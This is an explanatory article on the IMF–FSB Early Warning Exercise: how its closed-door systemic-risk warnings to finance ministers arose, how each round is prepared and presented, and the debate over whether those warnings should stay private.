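# The IMF–FSB Early Warning Exercise and the practice of giving systemic risk warnings only in private

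## Why governments asked for private warnings of financial crises

The Early Warning Exercise assesses unlikely but very damaging threats to the world economy. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) conduct it jointly twice a year. They present the results to finance ministers and central bank governors in a closed meeting and do not publish the warnings. The exercise grew out of the financial crisis of 2007–08. According to the IMF's *Forewarned Is Forearmed* (2010), policymakers believed after the crisis that there had been plenty of danger signs but that nobody had assembled them into a warning anyone could act on.

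### Who gives the warnings, and who hears them

The IMF has 191 member countries. It lends to members in financial trouble and monitors the economies of all members, which it calls surveillance. Each country appoints a governor, usually its finance minister or the head of its central bank, to the IMF's highest decision-making body. Because 191 governors are too many for a working discussion, a smaller group called the International Monetary and Financial Committee (IMFC) advises them. The IMFC is the audience for the Early Warning Exercise.

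The IMFC has 25 members, all ministers, central bank governors or people of comparable rank, according to the IMF (2026). Its seats match those on the Executive Board, the directors who run the IMF day to day, and each represents a single country or a group of countries, known as a constituency, according to the IMF's *Governance Structure*. With 25 seats for 191 countries, most members share a seat and depend on whoever occupies it to tell them what happened. The committee meets in spring and autumn, works by consensus without formal votes, and closes each meeting with a public communiqué that guides the IMF's work for the next half year. Its role is advisory, so it cannot order a government to do anything.

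The FSB is smaller than the IMF. In 2025 it had 70 member institutions, among them finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators from 25 jurisdictions. Their representatives sit in a plenary with others from international institutions and the bodies that write global financial standards. The plenary, chaired by Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, also decides by consensus. According to the FSB's *Organisational Structure and Governance*, the permanent staff in Basel number about 40, most of them on loan from the members. The FSB therefore knows a great deal about banks and markets through its members, while the IMF has a large staff of economists and nearly every country as a member.

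Both bodies took up the exercise at the request of the G20, a forum of large advanced and emerging economies. Its finance ministers and central bank governors meet regularly, and since November 2008 its heads of government have met too.

### Baselines, tails and triggers

Economic forecasters begin with a baseline, the course of events they think most likely, and treat possible departures from it as risks. A tail risk, named after the thin outer end of a probability curve, has a low probability and very large consequences. Systemic risk is the danger that trouble in one part of the financial system will spread and damage the whole economy. The exercise deals with tail risks that are also systemic.

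A list that IMF staff drew up in September 2013 shows the range of risks. *The IMF Response to the Global Crisis* (Robinson 2014), a background paper for the Independent Evaluation Office (IEO), the IMF's internal but independent evaluator, reproduced the list. Staff gave a "high" rating to long-lasting turbulence in emerging markets as the United States wound down its crisis-era monetary support, and a "low" rating to a global oil shock set off by geopolitical events. A finance minister has to plan for the turbulence now, but needs to know what to do about the oil shock if it happens.

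Writing while the crisis was still under way, IMF economists Ghosh, Ostry and Tamirisa (2009) argued in *Anticipating the Next Crisis* that nearly all crises combine an underlying vulnerability with a specific trigger. The vulnerability is a lasting weakness, such as a credit bubble or heavy borrowing in foreign currency. The trigger is the shock that turns this weakness into a crisis, and it can be almost anything, including political turmoil, a swing in export prices or trouble in another country.

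The collapse of the market for US subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with poor credit) triggered the 2007–08 crisis. The collapse was a relatively minor problem on its own, but it became catastrophic because house prices had risen very fast and a lightly regulated "shadow banking" system of investment banks and securitisation vehicles (entities that turn loans into tradable securities) had piled up debt. Many commentators noticed the rise in house prices, but far fewer saw how shadow banks would spread the losses from one market to all the others.

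Ghosh and colleagues argue that because nobody can foresee what will trigger a crisis, nobody can predict its date, so effort is better spent on finding and repairing weaknesses. They also consider a warning without a date a weak argument for costly measures. Banks dislike holding more capital because it cuts their profits, and homeowners like rising house prices, so a government that acts early will annoy both groups over a crisis that may never happen.

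### What the IMF missed before 2008

The IMF already had an early warning system of sorts, an internal screening of countries called the Vulnerability Exercise, which it had launched after the Asian crisis of the 1990s. The exercise still excluded advanced economies when the global financial crisis began in the United States, the largest of them, although members of the Executive Board and others had called for their inclusion.

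The IEO's review of those years, published in 2011, found that the IMF had given few clear warnings and that its main message had been optimistic. IMF teams had largely endorsed the policies and financial practices of the United States and the United Kingdom. The *Global Financial Stability Report*, the IMF's twice-yearly publication on financial risks, did identify some of the dangers at various times, but only in general terms, without estimating their scale, and alongside an optimistic overall outlook. The IMF's main economic forecast did not address these dangers. The alarms the IMF did raise were about large current account imbalances between countries and a possible sudden fall in the dollar, and nobody linked these to the risks building up inside the financial system.

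IMF staff paid too little attention to how a crisis in a rich country would affect other countries. Their standard economic models did not help, because they included money and asset markets in only the most rudimentary way. Departments also worked in what the IEO called silos, with country economists working separately from financial specialists. In one survey, almost half of the country economists who answered said they seldom or never used the *Global Financial Stability Report*. The reason they usually gave was that it contained nothing specific about their country. Departments reviewed one another's drafts, but too late for the comments to change much.

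Another cause was groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit and similar group to reason within one set of assumptions without challenging them. IMF economists broadly believed that market discipline and self-regulation would keep financial institutions out of serious trouble, and that crises did not happen in countries with sophisticated markets. They also deferred to those countries' central banks, which had more data and many highly qualified economists of their own. Several senior staff members told the evaluators that strong contrary views could "ruin one's career", and many believed there were limits to how far they could criticise the IMF's largest shareholders. The evaluators thought political pressure was a lesser cause overall, except possibly where it led staff to censor themselves.

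Staff had ignored or misread much of the data they held on credit growth and debt, so lack of information was not the core of the failure. The IMF needed no additional data to estimate the financial sector's losses in April 2008. IMF staff disputed parts of the review, but their reply supports this conclusion. They said they had cited many of the vulnerabilities in their work on the United States and the United Kingdom but had misjudged how much these mattered to the system as a whole (IMF, 2011).

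A joint exercise could plausibly fix the problems that came from poor coordination, by making separate departments and institutions combine what they knew. It is less clear how it would fix the groupthink, because economists who share the same view of the world will still share it in a closed meeting.

### The request and the trial run

Officials were discussing the idea before the G20 adopted it. In *Letter from IMF Managing Director Dominique Strauss-Kahn*, Strauss-Kahn (2008) told the G20 leaders on 6 November that any early warning system would have to bring together expertise then scattered across international and national bodies. A week later, he wrote a joint letter with Mario Draghi, chair of the Financial Stability Forum, the FSB's predecessor. Strauss-Kahn and Draghi (2008) promised that their institutions would cooperate in conducting early warning exercises. The IMF would assess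 risks passing between the wider economy and the financial system, and the Forum would look for weaknesses within the financial system.

The leaders met in Washington two days later. In their action plan, part of the G20's *Declaration of the Summit on Financial Markets and the World Economy* (2008), they told the IMF and an enlarged Forum to work together more closely and to "conduct early warning exercises", which the two institutions had already offered to do. The plan listed this among the actions due by 31 March 2009.

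At their next summit, on 2 April 2009, the leaders replaced the Forum with the FSB and widened its membership to include every G20 country. In the G20's *London Summit* (2009) statement, they also gave the new board the task of working with the IMF to provide early warning of risks and identify "the actions needed to address" them.

The leaders did not mention secrecy in either instruction; privacy was introduced when the exercise was designed. At a seminar on the proposed procedure before the trial run, the IMF's own directors supported the exercise but wanted more discussion of how widely to share the results (IMF, 2009). Officials clearly wanted a place to confer. In the G20's *Enhancing Sound Regulation and Strengthening Transparency*, a working group called for a "global table" at which national authorities could jointly assess systemic risks and coordinate their responses.

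The trial run took place in Washington on 25 April 2009. The IMF's *Provisional Agenda* (2009) scheduled it for an informal dialogue among ministers at 8 a.m., more than two hours before the formal session. The committee that met that day included Timothy Geithner for the United States, Zhou Xiaochuan for China and Christine Lagarde for France, with Draghi as an observer. In its public statement, the IMF's *Communiqué of the International Monetary and Financial Committee* (2009), the committee welcomed "the work so far" on the exercise but disclosed none of its findings. A full round followed that October at the annual meetings in Istanbul, also in private, as GlobalMarkets reported in *Early warnings will focus politicians’ minds, officials hope*.

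This sequence explains why the official histories give different dates for the start of the exercise. The IMF's factsheet *Early Warning Exercise (EWE)* (2023) puts its creation in 2008, while *Working to Support a Durable Global Recovery*, a chapter of the IMF's 2010 annual report, and Robinson both give 2009. The factsheet counts from the G20's request, and the other two count from the first rounds. In 2010 the IMF also mistakenly wrote that the G20 had given the task in late 2008 to a "newly-formed" FSB, which did not exist until April 2009.

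### Three aims and no dates

Robinson, citing an IMF briefing of September 2009, lists the exercise's three stated aims. The first is to find systemic vulnerabilities early enough for governments to correct them. The second is to warn when a tail risk appears about to materialise and suggest ways to limit the damage. The third is to rank policy advice and prepare contingency plans according to the probability and impact of each risk.

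The Early Warning Exercise does not aim to predict when a crisis will strike. The IMF (2010) said this in its paper on methods, and officials had already said it in Istanbul. John Lipsky, then the IMF's second-in-command, compared the exercise to a stress test of the global system, which checks what would break under strain.

The second aim fits a little awkwardly with this, since a warning that something is about to happen is a claim about timing. To reconcile the two, Ghosh and colleagues argued that governments will never remove every weakness, so an early warning system should also tell countries when to prepare for a crisis. Such a warning is much less specific than a forecast with a date, but it can still be wrong.

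Refusing to give dates is honest, but it makes the exercise very hard to evaluate. If the IMF warns ministers of a weakness and no crisis follows, the ministers may have fixed the problem, they may have been lucky, or the weakness may never have been serious. Outsiders cannot read the warnings, and would struggle to tell these cases apart even if they could.

### The published reports alongside it

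The IMF also warns at length in public. The *World Economic Outlook* covers the state of the world economy and gives the baseline forecast. The *Global Financial Stability Report* covers financial markets and the imbalances and vulnerabilities that could threaten them. The *Fiscal Monitor*, which the IMF launched in 2009, follows government budgets and debt. All three come out twice a year, just before the IMFC meets, so ministers can read them before the closed session. The *Regional Economic Outlook* reports cover five regions in more detail, and the IMF also publishes most of the staff reports from its regular consultations with each member country.

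The public reports are meant to cover risks probable enough to affect policy today, and the exercise those that might matter later, but in practice the two overlap. Robinson found that the public reports also discuss some tail risks, especially the *Global Financial Stability Report*. The oil shock that IMF staff rated "low" in September 2013 appeared in the *World Economic Outlook* a month later. Jonathan Ostry, who was leading the IMF's work on the exercise in 2009, expected this overlap from the start. GlobalMarkets quoted him in Istanbul as saying that the exercise's results would eventually show in the IMF's public reports.

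## How one round is prepared and delivered

The IMF and the FSB each prepare half of the exercise and give separate presentations in the same closed session. Most of what outsiders know about the preparation comes from interviews with participants. Robinson interviewed participants for the IEO, and Zettelmeyer returned to the subject for the same office four years later in *IMF Multilateral Financial Surveillance* (2018). For *Coordination Critical to Ensuring the Early Warning Exercise Is Effective* (2013), Brooks, Clarke and colleagues interviewed Canadian policymakers, IMF staff and a former IMFC member. The three accounts agree on the main steps but differ on some details.

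### Choosing the IMF's topic

IMF management appoints a senior staff member to run the exercise and chair an Early Warning Group. When Brooks and colleagues did their interviews in late 2012 and early 2013, the group had about eight people from the strategy, capital markets, fiscal affairs and research departments. Robinson also lists staff from the area departments, which follow individual countries. The group is small compared with the capital markets department, which alone had about 400 employees at the time of the interviews.

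The group first brainstorms about what could go wrong in the world economy, then takes its ideas to people outside the IMF. Its members visit large financial centres and talk to central bankers, hedge fund managers and bank economists. The IMF's chief economist hosts a conference call with leading academics. In spring 2013 the IMF also set up a Tail Risk Group of more junior staff, who did no other work on risk, to look for dangers missing from the official list. It reported to management before each of the twice-yearly meetings.

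The group draws up several possible topics and settles on the final choice with the First Deputy Managing Director, the IMF's second-in-command, who will deliver the presentation. Brooks et al. describe several rounds of negotiation at this stage between the First Deputy and colleagues. Some of the main decisions are made late, partly to keep the presentation up to date. Staff rule out the most extreme risks because they doubt ministers would discuss them usefully. Robinson thought the IMF needed another way to keep those risks in policymakers' minds.

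The team shows its draft to management and department heads, but the draft skips the IMF's standard review, in which other departments comment on a document before it goes out. According to Zettelmeyer, the team's leader works outside the normal hierarchy and answers directly to the First Deputy. This gives the team unusual freedom for such a tightly organised institution, but it also means that fewer specialists have a chance to catch mistakes.

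### What the models contribute

The IMF's 2010 paper on methods describes a mix of statistical techniques, databases, expert opinion and staff judgement, with no central crisis model. Much of the quantitative material comes from the Vulnerability Exercise, the IMF's internal screening of countries. The IMF added a version for advanced economies in spring 2009 and one for low-income countries in 2011. By summer 2013 the three versions covered 145 countries.

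Elie Canetti, an IMF adviser, included a sample table of results in slides that gave his personal views (Canetti 2013). The table rates 32 unnamed countries in seven areas: external accounts, growth and inflation, public finances, asset prices, companies, the financial sector and contagion from abroad. A country scores 0, 1 or 2 in each area, for low, medium or high vulnerability, and the scores add up to an overall rating. The ratings run from 2 to 11, out of a possible 14. "Country 10" has the highest rating, with a 2 in five areas but only a 1 for its financial sector, so anyone assessing its banks alone would have seen only medium vulnerability.

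Several kinds of tools produce these scores. With crisis-risk models, economists look for indicators that behaved unusually before past crises and check whether they are doing so again. A common version, which Canetti credits to the economists Kaminsky and Reinhart, sets a threshold for each indicator and flags any country that crosses it. Canetti added that this approach had a poor record of predicting crises.

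Sovereign risk measures cover whether a government can keep borrowing. IMF staff look at how much debt it must soon refinance, how far it would have to cut spending or raise taxes to stabilise its debt, and how slower growth would affect its budget. The Joint Vienna Institute's *Reading List* for an officials' training course on financial and external vulnerabilities includes the 2010 paper's pages on sovereign default risk.

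Staff also use market prices, such as the cost of insuring a government's bonds against default. Suppose this insurance costs 3% of the insured sum each year, and investors expect to lose 60% of their money in a default. Dividing 3 by 60 gives an implied default probability of about 5% a year. The true probability is probably lower, because sellers of insurance also want payment for bearing the risk.

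More seriously, market prices make weak early warnings because they tend to move when trouble has already begun. Canetti classed them as "near-coincident" indicators. According to his slides, US house prices departed from their trend in 2000 and began to collapse in 2006. Markets gave little useful warning for several years in between.

Economists use spillover analysis to estimate how trouble in one place would spread to others. They can assume that one bank fails and calculate the losses of the banks that lent to it. If those losses cause a second bank to fail, they repeat the calculation for its lenders, and continue until no more banks fail. Banks can also hurt each other even if they haven't lent to each other. They may depend on the same lenders, who withdraw from all of them at once, or hold the same assets, which lose value when one bank has to sell quickly. The sample table includes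 contagion through trade and banks, and the risk that distress in one government's debt will accompany distress in another's.

### From an indicator to a warning

This example uses invented numbers and a simplified version of the threshold method. Suppose economists have 200 yearly observations from many countries. A banking crisis followed within two years in 20 of them and not in the other 180. The economists want to know how well credit growth, measured as the rise in lending over three years in percentage points of GDP, would have warned of the crises. They try three thresholds and count the missed crises and false alarms for each.

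| Threshold for credit growth (illustrative) | Crises missed | False alarms | Sum of the two error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 3 of 20 (15%) | 72 of 180 (40%) | 55% |
| 15 points | 6 of 20 (30%) | 27 of 180 (15%) | 45% |
| 25 points | 13 of 20 (65%) | 9 of 180 (5%) | 70% |

They adopt the 15-point threshold because its rates of missed crises and false alarms have the lowest total. This treats the two kinds of error as equally bad. If they worried more about missing a crisis, they could choose 10 points and accept many more false alarms.

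The economists repeat the procedure for house prices and for banks' short-term borrowing from abroad, and get total error rates of 65% and 90%. Flags raised at random would have a total error rate of 100%, so they weight each indicator by how far its error rate falls below 100%. Credit growth gets a weight of 0.55, house prices 0.35 and foreign borrowing 0.10.

In Country A, credit has grown by 18 points and foreign borrowing has crossed its threshold, but house prices have not crossed theirs. The country's score is therefore 0.55 plus 0.10, or 0.65. Of the 25 past cases in the data that scored above 0.6, 10 were followed by a crisis, so the economists estimate Country A's risk at about 40%, compared with 10% for the average case, and mark it red.

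To find out whether the risk is systemic, the economists ask who else would lose money in a crisis in Country A. Banks in Country B have lent Country A $120 billion. They hold $60 billion of capital against $600 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 10%. If they lost a fifth of those loans, or $24 billion, their capital would drop to $36 billion and the ratio to 6%. The legal minimum is 8%, so they would have to raise new capital or lend less. Country C gets most of its foreign credit from Country B, so it would suffer too, even if it had no dealings with Country A.

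Ministers would therefore hear about a chain of losses that starts with a credit boom in Country A and ends with a shortage of credit in Country C. They could also hear a remedy, which is for banks in Country B to raise another $12 billion of capital beforehand so that the same loss would leave them exactly at the minimum. A real exercise would have far more indicators and links, and every estimate would be open to dispute.

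Before any of this reaches a minister, the economists who follow each country compare the model's rating with their own, and theirs is final. In the summer 2013 round, the two ratings agreed for two-thirds of the countries. Where they differed, the economists' rating was higher in half the cases and lower in the other half, according to Robinson. So the economists did not generally go easy on countries in that round, though the totals don't show whether they went easy on the most powerful ones.

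In 2021 the IMF published a new generation of the models that uses machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in data without a person specifying them all in advance. The IMF wanted to capture how different parts of an economy interact, including relationships that are hard to measure in normal times. By then the screening covered all member countries. Officials had already complained to Robinson that the older models were a black box, and machine learning can make that problem worse. The IMF's paper on the new models presents methods for explaining their results.

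### The FSB's half

The FSB's secretariat in Basel draws up a list of possible vulnerabilities from its own work, market intelligence and members' financial stability reports. The expert Analytical Group on Vulnerabilities examines the list, mostly using members' data. It estimates how likely each problem is and how much harm it could do, and reports to the Standing Committee on Assessment of Vulnerabilities. The committee can add topics or ask the experts to look at a problem differently. Its chair delivers the FSB's presentation to the ministers. When Robinson wrote in 2014, the chair was Agustín Carstens, then governor of Mexico's central bank.

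The accounts differ on who approves the final version. Brooks and colleagues report that the FSB's plenary approved the list of risks. Robinson says the plenary discussed an outline and staff settled the final presentation with the committee's chair. By 2018, according to Zettelmeyer, the whole committee received the presentation on a "no-objection" basis, so it went ahead unless a member objected. The procedure may have changed, but in all three accounts national officials saw the FSB's material before the ministers did. The IMF's team does not have to clear its draft with any government.

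*Multilateral Surveillance*, a chapter of a 2019 evaluation by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, found that the FSB's presentation prompted less discussion than the IMF's, partly because many listeners already knew the material. According to the IMF's factsheet, the IMF usually covers the medium to long term and the FSB the near term.

Accounts differ on how closely the teams work together. When Brooks and colleagues asked about coordination, one IMF staff member answered that "zero would not be a bad approximation". Both teams later told Zettelmeyer that they got on well and had coordinated in several rounds. Relations may have improved, or the staff member may have been exaggerating. Zettelmeyer found the presentations consistent but still not integrated, and saw this as a missed opportunity. Senior IMF officials told the evaluators in 2019 that merging them could make it harder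 to include late developments and unusual ideas.

### The joint list and why it ended

For the first few years the two institutions produced one joint document, the Early Warning List. It contained the main risks on which both agreed, and the IMF's Executive Board received it before hearing the presentations. They dropped it in 2012 because, according to Robinson, it took a great deal of work and the final presentations did not always have much to do with it. The IMF's team often made its main choices late, which helps explain the mismatch.

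In April 2013, Brooks and colleagues still described the list as a key objective of the IMF's team and wrote that each institution prepared its own. Their interviewees may have been thinking of the old practice or using the name loosely for whatever risks each side presented. Robinson's account is more reliable on this point because it directly covers the end of the list and the reasons for it.

Dropping the agreed list saved staff time, but the list had made the IMF and FSB decide which dangers they both took most seriously. It had also left a written statement that someone could later compare with events. Robinson cites its disappearance as an example of weakening collaboration between the two institutions.

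### A week before the meeting

About a week before the ministers meet, the IMF and the FSB brief the Executive Board. The briefing is oral, and the directors receive no documents. It should give them a chance to prepare their ministers, but many told Robinson they found the material hard to absorb without the presentation in front of them. They also knew the presentation might change before the ministers saw it. Senior officials in one major country did not know the briefing took place.

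### In the room

Each IMFC constituency may send two people to the session. This allowed 48 people when Zettelmeyer described the rule, as the IMFC then had 24 seats, and would allow 50 with today's 25. Robinson put the total in the room at about 80. The others included IMF management and some department heads, FSB staff, observers, G20 representatives and a few special guests.

The meeting is fairly large for a confidential one, but most countries are absent. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office calculated in 2019 that fewer than a third of the IMF's members had direct access to the presentations.

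Only the speakers chosen to lead the discussion receive papers in advance. Brooks and colleagues report that the IMF and the FSB each present for about 15 minutes. They also report that the IMF's slides at the time used traffic-light colours for countries, with red for trouble, which could embarrass the minister of a country shown in red. The IMF kept the full ratings from the Vulnerability Exercise internal, although its staff could tell a government its own rating.

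The discussion that follows is informal. Nobody takes official minutes, the chair does not sum up, and the Executive Board receives no report of what ministers said. The organisers want participants to speak without a script, and an agreed conclusion would require negotiation they want to avoid. Without a conclusion, nobody has a task to carry out, and Robinson found little attempt at follow-up.

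The conversation continues over breakfast the next morning, among a smaller group of the committee's most influential members. They speak without notes and interrupt each other. Some past participants told Brooks and colleagues that the breakfast mattered at least as much as the session. If so, an important part of the exchange happens with even fewer countries present.

### What happens to the slides

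After the meeting, the FSB sends its presentation to its members. The IMF keeps its presentation confidential, even from many of its senior staff, who told Robinson they did not know what it had contained or what ministers had said about it.

The IMF does keep a record of what it presents. Zettelmeyer reviewed the "storyboards", the written versions of the presentations, for every round from 2013 to 2017. An evaluator with permission can therefore check what the IMF warned about and when. The ministers' replies have no equivalent record and survive only in memories and any private notes. Some of the content also reaches the public later, as Jonathan Ostry expected in 2009. IMF staff use the exercise to choose topics for the *Global Financial Stability Report*, and look for ways to put the exercise's main messages into speeches and blog posts.

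### What is known about the rounds since 2019

The evaluators described the subjects of the IMF's presentations up to October 2018. Much less is public about the rounds since then. The IMF's January 2023 factsheet still describes a twice-yearly exercise with the FSB, and a later agenda shows it was still on the calendar in autumn 2025.

The IMF's published agenda for the committee's meeting of 16 and 17 October 2025 lists a "Restricted Session" on the Early Warning Exercise from 5:30 to 7:15 p.m. on the first day, after an introductory session on the world economy. A "Restricted Breakfast" on policy challenges was scheduled for 7 the next morning, before the formal plenary at 11. The agenda gives no topic for the exercise.

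The timetable closely matches the one participants described more than a decade earlier, with a closed session on the first afternoon and a smaller meeting over breakfast. If each institution still spoke for 15 minutes, ministers had about an hour and a quarter for discussion.

Governments that took part have not necessarily told their parliaments about the exercise. The Dutch finance minister, Eelco Heinen, attended the October 2025 IMFC meeting on behalf of the Dutch-Belgian constituency because the Belgian minister was absent. The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Verslag van de IMF jaarvergadering, G20 en CFMCA 2025 in Washington D.C* (2025), its report to parliament on the meetings, covers trade tensions, IMF voting shares, and lending to Ukraine and Argentina in some detail but does not mention the exercise.

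The following spring the Netherlands held the seat for the 16-country constituency. Heinen (2026) again did not mention the exercise in the report on the April meetings, *Verslag van de Voorjaarsvergadering 2026 van het IMF en de ministeriële vergaderingen*, but wrote that ministers had paid much attention to artificial intelligence, including the danger that markets were overvaluing technology companies and that these companies had become too entangled with one another. Ministers may have discussed this in the closed session, the open ones or both.

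The FSB's public warnings offer a slightly better clue to its half of the exercise. In April 2026 its chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors that the conflict in the Middle East and existing weaknesses could cause several shocks at once. According to the FSB's summary (2026), the letter singled out government bond markets, asset valuations and private credit, which is lending by investment funds and other firms that are not banks. The FSB prepares its part of the exercise from the same year-round work, and Zettelmeyer found that its presentations stayed close to the kind of material found in published reports. The ministers therefore probably heard about at least some of the same risks in private, but this is only an inference. The FSB's warnings don't indicate the IMF's topic, since the IMF's team had moved well beyond financial markets in several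 earlier rounds.

The public statement at the end of the committee's meetings has changed. According to the Dutch reports, members have been unable to agree on a joint communiqué since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the chair has issued a statement instead. The October 2025 agenda still included approval of a communiqué, but that meeting also ended with a chair's statement.

These documents do not show what the IMF and the FSB warned about in October 2025, what ministers said in reply, or whether every round since 2019 went ahead, including those during the pandemic. The last detailed descriptions of the rules on attendance and record-keeping date from 2018 and 2019, so the rules may have changed since then.

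## Three views on whether the warnings should stay private

In its current factsheet on the exercise, the IMF does not explain why it keeps the warnings secret. John Lipsky, then its second-in-command, gave two reasons in the 2010 IMF article that introduced the paper on methods. Since then, evaluators and academics have proposed publishing part of the material or letting more officials hear it. The case for publishing nearly everything comes mainly from an older dispute about secrecy at the IMF and the World Bank, which also produced some of the best arguments for privacy.

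### Keep the warnings private

Lipsky's first reason for keeping the content confidential, he wrote in the IMF article, was "to facilitate the most candid exchange of views". Ministers are supposed to talk in the session as well as listen. A finance minister may frighten depositors by admitting in public that the country's banks are short of capital, but can admit it in a closed room and ask what others did about a similar problem. Most of the officials and Executive Directors whom Robinson interviewed valued this conversation more than the warnings. If they are right, publishing the slides would give the public the less useful part of the exercise and might make the conversation less candid.

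The other reason was to avoid confusion with the IMF's main forecast. Suppose the IMF expects the world economy to grow by 3% and also shows ministers what would happen if one large economy stopped growing. If the slides were public, newspapers might report the bad case as the IMF's prediction. This is a weaker argument for secrecy because, according to Robinson, every *World Economic Outlook* included alternative scenarios by 2014. The IMF evidently trusted its readers to tell a scenario from a forecast.

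Zettelmeyer also argued that confidentiality was "essential to attract the interest of the highest level of policymakers". Ministers are busy at these meetings, and they may make time for something they cannot read elsewhere. Nearly everyone Robinson asked said that ministers and governors were very keen to attend, but the chance to talk to other ministers might be enough to draw them even without the secrecy.

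At a seminar in Istanbul in 2009, Jean-Pierre Landau, then deputy governor of the French central bank, made the most serious argument for keeping the warnings private. He said that if you publish your findings, you might set off the crisis you fear and "deprive yourself of the market's self-correcting function", GlobalMarkets reported. Jonathan Ostry of the IMF agreed that this was a real concern.

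A public warning could cause the crisis it was meant to prevent. If the IMF announces that a country's banks depend too heavily on short-term loans from abroad, each foreign lender has to guess what the others will do. The lenders who withdraw first get their money back, so even one who thinks the banks are sound has a reason to withdraw. The banks then have to sell assets quickly at low prices, and the losses may ruin them. The warning was true, but without it the banks might have had time to find safer funding.

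Privacy can also give a government time to act. At an IMF (2001) forum on transparency, Robert Wescott, a former IMF and White House economist, imagined a finance minister who has to hold government pay rises to 1% and needs two or three months to win over coalition partners. If the public learns first that the IMF recommended the limit, a union may go on strike and the plan may fail. In his second example, IMF staff discover a looming problem in a country whose government they trust. They could promise to tell nobody, provided the government dealt with it within three to six months.

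Thomas Dawson, who chaired the forum for the IMF, compared the IMF's relationship with a member country to that of a doctor and patient or a lawyer and client. A government that expects the IMF to reveal everything will tell it less.

Neither speaker wanted total secrecy. Wescott saw no drawback to publishing better economic data and had doubts only about publishing policy discussions. Dawson conceded that earlier fears about releasing IMF reports on countries seemed to have been unfounded. He also said somebody must later review the IMF's decisions independently and openly, or the IMF would have no basis for learning from experience.

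Critics object that a warning is of little use if hardly anyone hears it. Lipsky replied that IMF staff also raised the main results in their discussions with individual governments, and that the gist of those talks appeared in documents from the annual consultations. A country absent from the ministers' meeting could therefore still learn what concerned it. This works only if the staff who visit the country know what the warning was, and many senior staff didn't know.

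### Publish the warnings

The comparison with a doctor works best when the patient is the only person at risk. In a systemic crisis, people in other countries may lose their jobs and savings because of a weakness they were never told about. They have a stronger claim to that information than a stranger has to a patient's medical record.

Joseph Stiglitz, then chief economist of the World Bank, made the general case for openness in an Oxford Amnesty Lecture in January 1999. The lecture was about governments and public institutions, ten years before the exercise began, but much of it applies. He argued that officials like secrecy partly because it protects them from blame. If a policy fails, they can claim that things would have been worse without it. Outsiders have too little information to dispute this, so they judge officials by results, which may owe more to luck than to skill. This problem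 is acute for the Early Warning Exercise, because outsiders cannot compare its warnings with what happened later.

Secrecy may also make the advice worse. To keep a secret, officials consult fewer people and leave out some who could have spotted a mistake. More mistakes make officials more defensive, so they consult even fewer people. This resembles the groupthink that the IEO found at the IMF before 2008. However, publication only lets people object, and officials can still ignore them. The IMF's optimistic reports from those years were public, and outside critics did not correct them in time.

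Stiglitz also thought that citizens had a basic right to the information because they had paid for it. He said that the less directly an agency answers to the public, the more open it should be. By that standard the IMF and the FSB should be very open, because voters don't choose the people who run them. Landau's remarks in Istanbul also support openness. According to GlobalMarkets, he said that deciding when to prick a bubble was a "social choice" and not a technical one. If so, it is odd to leave the public out of the decision.

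Campaigners turned similar principles into proposed rules. The Global Transparency Initiative, a network of civil society groups, announced nine of them in September 2006 on the fringes of the World Bank and IMF annual meetings (*GTI Launches Transparency Charter*, 2006). Its *Transparency Charter for International Financial Institutions* demanded a presumption of disclosure, with limited exceptions and a right to appeal to an independent body. A year later, the network found "serious deficits" in the IMF's own transparency and pointed out that IMF decisions had enormous effects on national budgets, aid, foreign investment and debt (Global Transparency Initiative, 2007).

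These rules would greatly change the present arrangement. The IMF would have to justify keeping each warning secret, and someone it did not control could overrule its decisions.

Advocates of publication also expect public pressure to make ministers act. Wescott called transparency "a bit overrated", but he gave the IMF forum a good example of its effect. In 1998 Poland's finance minister, Leszek Balcerowicz, released the concluding statement of an IMF visit to the press for the first time. Wescott's team answered the first questions in vague official language. Then a reporter who had evidently read the statement asked how the government was supposed to achieve the 0.8% deficit cut the team had recommended.

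Stiglitz's example was Martin Feldstein, who spoke openly about growing budget deficits while chairing President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers. Feldstein did not change the policy, but Stiglitz believed the warnings helped form the consensus behind the deficit reductions of the 1990s. This is encouraging for slow problems such as public debt, but a warning that takes ten years to work may be useless in a banking crisis.

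Publishing the warnings would also get them to every government at once, including those that did not attend the session. Many policymakers told Robinson that they heard little about the session even when their own minister had attended. The problem was worse for members that shared a seat, because their representatives did not always brief the other countries in the group. IMF staff partly blamed the crowded timetable.

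The main objection to publication, raised by Landau, is that it could cause a panic. Stiglitz answered with the example of shouting "fire" in a crowded theatre. If there really is a fire, somebody has to tell the audience in a way that lets them leave safely. The theatre should also have lighted exit signs beforehand, and there should be an investigation afterwards. The danger of panic is therefore a reason to choose carefully when and how to warn, but not to withhold the warning for ever. Stiglitz added that withheld information eventually comes out in large, disruptive bursts, while a steady flow makes each item less important. Dawson, on the other side of the argument, agreed that markets had preferred the steady flow.

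The theatre example has a weakness, because lenders leaving a bank can destroy it even if it was sound, while people leaving a theatre do not make the fire worse. Stiglitz allowed an exception that covers part of this problem. He said that if the World Bank revealed weaknesses in a country's banks before anyone had repaired them, governments would stop asking it for help. This is a large concession because systemic warnings are often about weak banks.

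Stiglitz also accepted that officials may need to deliberate in private for a while. But he worried that "the time is never ripe for public discussion", because one delicate moment follows another. Anyone who allows temporary secrecy therefore needs a way to ensure it ends.

### Divide the material

Most of the people who have studied the exercise closely want to keep the meeting closed but release more information from it. Robinson thought much of the IMF's analysis was not especially confidential, because outsiders were discussing many of the same issues. He proposed that the First Deputy Managing Director brief the Executive Board after each session on the main points and any follow-up. The IMF could also tell the public more, perhaps in a speech by one of its leaders. Robinson considered letting more people attend, but noted that the meeting was already large.

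He would have kept the Vulnerability Exercise internal so that it remained purely technical. If the IMF published a rating for every country, governments would have a strong reason to argue about their scores. But he thought the IMF could consider publishing its internal list of global risks. Readers could already work out most of the list from the risk tables in the IMF's published country reports.

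Robinson's example of a missed opportunity is the April 2013 exercise, in which the IMF warned ministers to prepare for volatility when the United States wound down its crisis-era monetary support, and recommended specific measures for emerging markets. In its published *World Economic Outlook*, the IMF expressed much less concern about the same risk. The following month, government borrowing costs in emerging markets began to rise by much more than standard models had predicted. Robinson suggested that greater openness might have been useful, though a month would have left little time to act on a public warning.

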